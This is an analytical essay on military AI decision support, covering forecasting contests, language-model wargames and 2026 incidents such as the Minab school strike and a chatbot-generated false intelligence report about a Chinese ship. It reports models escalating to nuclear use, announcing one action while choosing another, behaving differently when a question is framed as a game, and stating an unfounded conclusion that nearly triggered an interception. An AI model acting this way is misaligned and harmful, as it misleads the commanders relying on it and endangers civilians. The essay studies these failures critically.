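Vendors sell military software both for identifying vehicles and for judging plans, and these uses call for different tests. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses that governments and companies have proposed into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness includes mapping where forces are, planning includes resupply and choosing targets, and prediction includes forecasting unrest or the outcome of a battle. Many products do all three, and a good result on one task is no reason to trust the product with another.

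### Five tasks and what they demand

The table sorts five common tasks by what makes a system's answers hard to get right or hard to check.

| Task | Does it need a causal answer? | Relevant data | Can the enemy change the conditions? | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | No, a correct label is enough | Many images of common equipment, few of rare or new types | Yes, with camouflage and decoys | Within minutes if someone checks, otherwise perhaps never |
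| Fusing reports | Partly, because it matters how each report arose | Many reports, few with a confirmed truth | Yes, by hiding or planting false reports | Hours or days |
| Planning supply | Yes, but people know most of the mechanisms | Plentiful, from the army's own records | Partly, by attacking roads and depots | Days, as shortages |
| Proposing courses of action | Yes for ranking options, no for listing them | Few comparable battles | Yes, by adapting to the plan | After the operation, and never for rejected options |
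| Predicting an enemy's response | Yes | Very few cases | Yes, the enemy chooses the outcome | Often soon, but the reason stays unclear |

Fusing reports correctly requires knowing what caused each one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tank company is in a village, and a report of tanks is four times as likely if the company is there (invented figures). One report raises the chance to 50%. Three independent reports raise it to 94%, but if all three repeat the same villager's story, the chance stays at 50%. A system that counts reports without tracing their origin will be far too confident. Probasco and colleagues describe a similar problem with sensors, where one sensor produces so much data from a single area that both people and computers give it too much weight.

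Supply planning also needs causal answers, since a planner has to know how rerouting a convoy will affect deliveries. But engineers know how much fuel a truck burns per kilometre, and the army owns the records. Predicting when engines will need repair is similar. Probasco and colleagues list it under prediction, alongside forecasting combat outcomes, although armies, unlike engines, adapt to being monitored.

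A system that lists possible courses of action is much easier to use safely than one that ranks them. Officers can discard the bad suggestions on a list, and one good idea they had missed may justify the time spent reading it. To rank the options, the system must predict how each would affect an opponent who will respond. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that few tactical or operational models had ever passed adequate validation, apart from those based on physics.

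An enemy's response is the hardest outcome to predict and to learn from. If an army moves troops to a border and no attack follows, the troops may have deterred one, or the enemy may never have planned one. A skilled enemy can also make prediction useless by acting at random. If someone plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, nobody can guess their move correctly more than a third of the time, on average.

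### Arguments about command and judgment

Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people will interact with it. A tool that calculates what a sniper could see from a given point has a clear scope. Some vendors demonstrate language models as all-purpose assistants that identify units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone. Users are likely to give such a system tasks that nobody has tested it on.

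Probasco and colleagues are most sceptical of predictions about people. Meteorologists have plentiful measurements and understand the physics, yet they can forecast the weather reliably only about a week ahead. People's intentions can be inferred only from their words and actions, and there are at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from. The researchers therefore prefer a system to report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, rather than a 90% chance of an uprising. A commander can't learn from either statement what would prevent the uprising, and the first helps only if it includes the number of cases. If unrest followed in 9 cases out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

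Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, writing in 2022, hold that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a building is an enemy command post and not a home. Counting only the good and harm at stake, a strike is worthwhile if:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm, which means p > harm / (harm + benefit)

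If a commander considers hitting a home nine times as bad as destroying a command post is good, a strike is justified only when the probability that the building is a command post exceeds 90%. The law of war sets further limits. More images can improve the estimate of that probability, but they can't show whether nine is the right number. If a system assesses 1,000 buildings a day instead of 10, the commander also faces that value judgment a hundred times as often.

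The argument is convincing about what a decision needs, but people may not supply it. A language model can suggest the figure of nine as easily as the probability, and an officer who accepts both has let the model make the judgment as well as the prediction. An army can guard against this by having commanders set such thresholds in writing before they see any predictions.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command needs abduction, and that learning from examples does not supply it. Abduction is coming up with an explanation for incomplete or surprising evidence. For example, if an enemy suddenly stops shelling a bridge, it may be short of ammunition or may be planning to cross.

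This now looks too strong as a permanent limit. In the ACED tests, GPT-6 Astra repaired and correctly explained 43% of the unfamiliar systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster gives up a similar doubt about language models' insight because they now solve important open problems in mathematics. But GPT-6 Astra could experiment on each system, while a military staff has few ways to experiment on an enemy's intentions. A model may therefore produce good explanations of the silence at the bridge when nobody can tell which is true.

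Advocates of rapid adoption reply that delay is risky too. The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, says in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove where they slow deployment. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

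The argument from speed is sound for some tasks. Suppose a staff needs six hours to make a plan and gets 80% of plans right, but in 40% of cases the situation has changed by then and the plan is useless. Then only 48% of its plans are both right and in time. A system that takes ten minutes and is right 60% of the time would do better. For next month's fuel deliveries, though, a six-hour delay does no harm, so the staff's more accurate planning is better. The strategy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of task.

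Advocates also point out that unaided staffs make mistakes, an argument that doesn't appear in the strategy itself. Human errors, such as the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, are a good reason to compare staffs with and without a system, and to accept an imperfect system if staffs do better with it. They don't justify adopting a system without that comparison.

### What forecasting contests show

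Probasco and colleagues expressed their doubts about prediction in 2024, when AI was clearly worse than the best human forecasters. AI has since caught up on many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best forecasting bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals' team led by an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026.

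Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the teams were equally good. The gap and the p-value imply a margin of error of about 6 points, which means the professionals could be about 6 points better or worse than the bots, but a lead like the one in 2025 is very unlikely. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The four best individual forecasters were all human.

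In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

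Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI forecasters follow market prices and so overreact to news when the market does. It also objects that the forecasting questions are mostly short-term. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Good Judgment sells human forecasts and *Tetlock Among the Machines* is by someone who works with a company that builds AI forecasters. The objection about short-term questions matters most to a military planner, who may need to know what an enemy will do next year.

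The contests weaken the argument that people should make forecasts about human affairs because software can't. But a tie shows only that AI is about as accurate as skilled people, who may do badly on a hard question. Contest questions also have clear wording and a fixed date, and much of the evidence is public. One question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Legislators seldom try to deceive forecasters about such things, but an enemy planning an attack has good reason to.

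### Why a good forecast may not help a commander choose

Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that the enemy will attack a bridge this week, and the commander will toss a coin to decide whether to reinforce it. The forecast is an average over both choices:

P(attack) = 0.5 × P(attack | do(reinforce)) + 0.5 × P(attack | do(not reinforce))

Reinforcing the bridge might cut the risk from 50% to 10%, leave it at 30%, or provoke the enemy and raise it from 10% to 50%. The average of the risks with and without reinforcement is 30% in all three cases, so a forecaster who says 30% would earn the same average score in each. But the commander should reinforce in the first case and hold back in the third.

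Asking forecasters how likely an attack is if the commander reinforces doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcing. Commanders usually reinforce after a warning, so reinforced bridges may suffer more attacks, as escorted convoys did in the pooled records. The question should specify that a coin toss decides whether the commander reinforces. Even then, only one of the two choices happens, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

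Forecasts are still enough for decisions that don't affect the event being forecast, such as where to camp when a river may flood. Telling the Future says the real challenge may now be to work out how to use accurate forecasts. For a commander, much of that challenge is estimating what effect an order would have when the forecast gives only the chance of an event.

### Language models in wargames

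Wargames come closer to this problem because the players choose actions and face the response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models, including GPT-4, make decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025.

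Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed when the scenario did. All the models in these studies are now obsolete.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn went as follows:

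1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
3. The program revealed both actions at once. The side that had escalated more gained territory, in proportion to the difference.
4. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them more severe. The opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

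At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so refusing to make concessions may have been good play. A real leader who used nuclear weapons would face consequences that the game leaves out.

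GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. These figures support Payne's conclusion that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. They are weaker evidence that the deadline caused the difference because, as Payne acknowledges, each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the stakes and the story changed along with it. Researchers could separate these effects by running every scenario both with and without a deadline.

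Payne also reports that opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But models tended to make threats in crises that were already escalating, and the figure doesn't show what the opponents would have done otherwise. Because the accident rule makes some actions more severe by chance, researchers could investigate this by comparing replies to those actions with replies to similar ones that had no accident, though they would need many more than 21 games.

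*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models chose from fixed lists of options. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the choices on escalation were to threaten or use nuclear weapons, but less than 2% were to use them.

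The gap between this result and the nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games is partly due to the number of decisions in a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules and the models, and from the way a crisis builds up over several turns.

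Inconsistency is a more serious problem for decision support. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed. An officer who asked once would not know that the answer could vary. Some of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells a military chatbot, but these findings are unlikely to help sell one.

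The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and good advice may differ too. Advice that changes with the language used is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same decision in different languages. In the scenario, only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and there had already been nine rounds of escalation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

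Prompts can make models escalate a conflict more or less. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and escalation fell sharply when prompts stressed norms.

None of this shows that models are more warlike than people. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, but in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both human participants and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Some of the escalation in wargames may therefore come from scenarios that would lead any player to escalate.

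A model may also behave differently in a game than it would in an operations room. In the language experiment, several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Simulations without people can't show how officers would respond to a model's advice, and there has been no nuclear war between great powers against which to check the results. A wargame can still reveal faults that should rule a system out. An army shouldn't use a system to recommend negotiation or a nuclear threat if its advice switches between the two on identical facts.

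### Conditions for use

Probasco and colleagues don't reject these systems, and their recommendations all concern the people and organisations that use them. A later report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes largely the same recommendations. Together, these recommendations and the tests described in earlier sections give five conditions.

The commander should write down which tasks, places and conditions the system is for. A supply-planning system, for example, might estimate fuel needs and delivery times for truck convoys in one sector, but not predict attacks or assign escorts. The commander should also specify when to switch the system off, such as after its estimates have been wrong by more than a fifth two days in a row. Staff must practice planning without the system so that they can still do it when the system is off.

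A system that recognises flooded buildings in Houston may not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. The army should test it on cases from where it will operate, and have an opposing team try to mislead it with decoys or false reports. A system that plans supplies needs less of this testing than one that interprets enemy movements.

Probasco and colleagues recommend study and practice for all operators, and a formal examination for those who support lethal decisions. Because people tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias), the examination should include cases in which the system is wrong. If it included 20 such cases and operators had to catch at least 16 of the errors, someone who catches half of such errors on average would pass less than 1% of the time, and someone who catches 90% would pass about 96% of the time.

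A learned system may need recertification after a change, because a new model, sensor or enemy weapon can invalidate earlier tests, and so can a change in how people work. According to a report that Probasco and colleagues cite, the Israeli military at first used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight, but staff stopped reviewing the results one by one after October 2023. Even if the software was the same, the earlier checks on people and software together no longer applied.

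This condition conflicts with the Department of War's aim of fielding new models within 30 days. At ten independent trials a day, a unit would need all 30 days to complete the 300 failure-free trials needed to claim a failure rate below 1%. In the meantime, an army could keep using the tested version unless it has a fault more dangerous than an untested replacement.

**Incident records.** Each unit should have an officer who records errors and harm, as safety officers already record accidents. The records should include near misses and how often the unit used the system, because ten errors in 100 uses call for a different response from ten in 10,000. Probasco and colleagues also suggest publishing some of the reports. Other armies could then avoid the same errors, and an opponent might be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

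## What two military failures of 2026 show

During its 2026 war with Iran, the US military hit a school with missiles and nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report about the ship's cargo. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the school and did not answer reporters' questions about the ship. Outsiders can check some facts about the school against satellite images and public web pages, but they depend on anonymous officials for nearly everything that happened inside the military.

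### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts it at at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

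Military Times also cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images and a Reuters investigation of the school's online presence. The account of the analyst's note comes from unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

| What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
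| The building stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them, between 2013 and 2016 | Satellite images |
| By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings | Satellite images |
| The school had a website and active social media accounts | Public web pages |
| In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a tool that had no link to the target database | Unnamed sources |
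| Over the following years, others reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database | Unnamed sources |
| The site went into the Maven targeting system as a Guard facility and came out as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| Maven's software was partly to blame | Disputed |

The target database was clearly out of date, but old imagery may not be the reason. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Images from 2019 would already have shown the wall and the soccer pitch, but the label was outdated and still described a military site.

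According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, so Minab's entry was probably not the only outdated one.

Staff also had little time to find such errors. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order for such a large assault left less time to finalise targets. Preparing target lists had once taken hours, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

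Palantir, the company that makes Maven, presents this speed as an achievement. In a clip quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets in an earlier war took 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes. Sankar is promoting his company's product and may be leaving out the work of later reviewers, but five minutes is not much time to find out that a naval building has become a school.

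Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and that the team at Central Command, which ran the strikes, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. It is unclear whether such a review would have caught the error, or whether anyone began target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

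### Three explanations of the strike

Officials involved in the investigation describe smaller failures that added up, including that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The third explanation appeared in March, months before these officials spoke. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame the people who analyse images and build target lists. They argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it.

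These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The false label came from a database that people maintained. Nobody has reported that Maven misread an image of the school or that a language model invented a fact about it. Albergotti's sources say the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school, so the outdated label is the best-supported cause of the strike.

But software can contribute to an error without malfunctioning. If planning had been slower, the label would still have been wrong, but someone might have had time to question it, or the site might not have been among the first day's targets. Reliance on Maven may therefore also have been a cause, although the evidence for this is weaker because it rests on unnamed officials and on a guess about what staff would have done without it.

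Staff who rely on a software check that doesn't exist can do worse than staff with no software. In an invented example, people catch 70% of stale entries when they believe nobody else will check, and 40% when they believe the software checks too. If the software does check and catches 70%, and its misses are unrelated to theirs, together they miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of stale entries, compared with the 30% that people miss alone. If the software doesn't check for stale entries, they miss 60%.

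Palantir's statement is consistent with this kind of failure. The officials didn't know why staff expected Maven to flag stale information. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that users of such tools often develop a different understanding of what the tools do. A buyer should therefore ask which errors a system does not look for, and make sure the staff who use it know.

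After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This somewhat supports the claim that AI could have caught the error in Minab, but confirming it would take a test. Testers could add to the database some sites whose use is known to have changed and some whose use hasn't, then count how many of each the system flags. The signs at Minab were easy to see, but the models in CounterCount often missed altered details that people noticed.

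The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also uncertain. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for Maven, while Military Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

The evidence for the four possible kinds of fault therefore varies in strength. It is well established that the data were stale, but no model error has come to light. The 2019 note, the school's website and the changes visible from above were relevant context that went unused. Human checking failed repeatedly, starting when reviews of the building left the database unchanged. More people approving targets at the same speed might not have helped. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who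 began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

United Nations investigators found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". That finding doesn't depend on how much of the blame belongs to the software and how much to the staff. President Trump has said nobody may ever be able to establish what happened.

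### A chatbot's guess in the form of an intelligence report

The second case became public on 18 September through CNN's reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Many other outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN's sources, so they add no independent evidence. According to those sources, this is what happened in the spring:

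1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated across the military.
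4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

Some of these details are better supported than others. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and only two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about how China would have responded. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

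The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. If the analyst had sent colleagues a chat window with an answer about nuclear components, they would probably have asked where the answer came from. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst instead sent the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Their trust made sense as long as reports in this format usually came from people who had weighed the evidence. But the format doesn't cause anyone to weigh the evidence, so putting a guess into it doesn't verify the guess.

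Suppose that 90% of the claims in vetted reports are right, but only 50% of those in unvetted chatbot reports (invented figures). If a fifth of all reports in the standard format now come unvetted from chatbots, 82% of claims are right overall. A reader who still assumes 90% is slightly overconfident on average but far too confident about the chatbot reports, and can't tell from the format which ones those are.

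The second step could have caused this damage without adding any error. The AI might have scored perfectly on a test of how faithfully it rewrites an analyst's findings. The report needed a record of where the claim came from, including which sources supported it and that a chatbot had drawn the inference. The officials had to discover the chatbot's role for themselves, so the report evidently didn't make it obvious.

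Nobody has reported stale data in this case. The main fault was a model error, although outsiders can't tell how bad it was without knowing what the cargo was. The intelligence may have pointed to something harmless, or it may have been too limited to identify the cargo, in which case the chatbot should have declined to identify it. It isn't clear whether the chatbot ignored context that would have corrected its answer. Human checking failed twice, when the analyst accepted the answer and when readers accepted the report, before it worked at the last moment.

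Accounts of the first step also differ, which matters for prevention. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the secret intelligence to the chatbot, while Ynet reports that the chatbot itself combined it with public information. If the chatbot found the material itself, the analyst may never have seen the evidence behind the answer and would have had more trouble checking it.

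It isn't clear what led officials to look again, so it is hard to know whether the military has a reliable safeguard or was lucky. Other near misses may have gone unnoticed, and one of CNN's sources said this kind of error was not isolated in the intelligence community. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials said the government has no single standard for verifying AI output. Several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

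A correct observation never reached the commanders in the Minab case, and in the ship case they received a false one that looked like any other report. Better AI might have helped in both cases, but so would requiring a source and date for every claim used to justify an operation, and requiring someone to check both before the operation begins.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

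Two cases can't show whether AI makes military operations more or less dangerous for civilians on average. In November, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records reports of civilian harm, published an analysis of many more strikes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) covers American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

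| US strikes in Somalia, as counted by Airwars | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, which could be partly chance. If every strike had carried the same risk of harming civilians, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would still arise about a quarter of the time.

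The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians, although the White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. Bot Mutiny adds that The Intercept also reported that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

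Looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without AI. They are a confounder because they applied throughout the two years with Maven, but only for about the last nine months of the two years before it.

Adjusting for the number of strikes doesn't separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules. One of Maven's aims is to find more targets, so it may have caused part of the increase in strikes. Deaths per strike would then leave out some of the harm Maven caused, while total deaths would include those from strikes that the new rules would have produced anyway.

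The choice of years matters too. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars totals by president. Trump's first term had 276 strikes or ground operations and at least 134 alleged civilian deaths, or 49 per 100 operations. The two previous presidents' terms had 67 operations and at least 59 alleged deaths, or 88 per 100. The rate was lower in the period that includes Maven's first years, but this comparison has the same confounders and mixes raids with air strikes, so it is not evidence that Maven saved lives.

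The death counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that 91 to 167 civilians died over the whole campaign, based on reports that it graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. US forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars depends largely on local reporting, so its count could also rise if journalists and residents reported a larger share of the deaths.

The biggest gap is that the public doesn't know which strikes used Maven. Shabibi's article compares two periods, and some or most of the strikes in the second may not have involved AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish. The headline accurately describes what happened in Somalia, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about cause. The article's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is fair, but the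 same figures can't show that Maven increased it.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which AI reportedly played a direct part. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. A score for detecting vehicles doesn't measure that kind of mistake.

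Airwars' records would allow a somewhat better comparison, between the nine months after March 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven was not yet in use, and the months after December. If harm per strike had already risen by the summer, the rules would be a more likely explanation than Maven. But with so few strikes, only a large difference would be noticeable. The Pentagon could make a much better comparison because it can find out which strikes used Maven and compare them with others under the same rules, in the same area and against similar targets.
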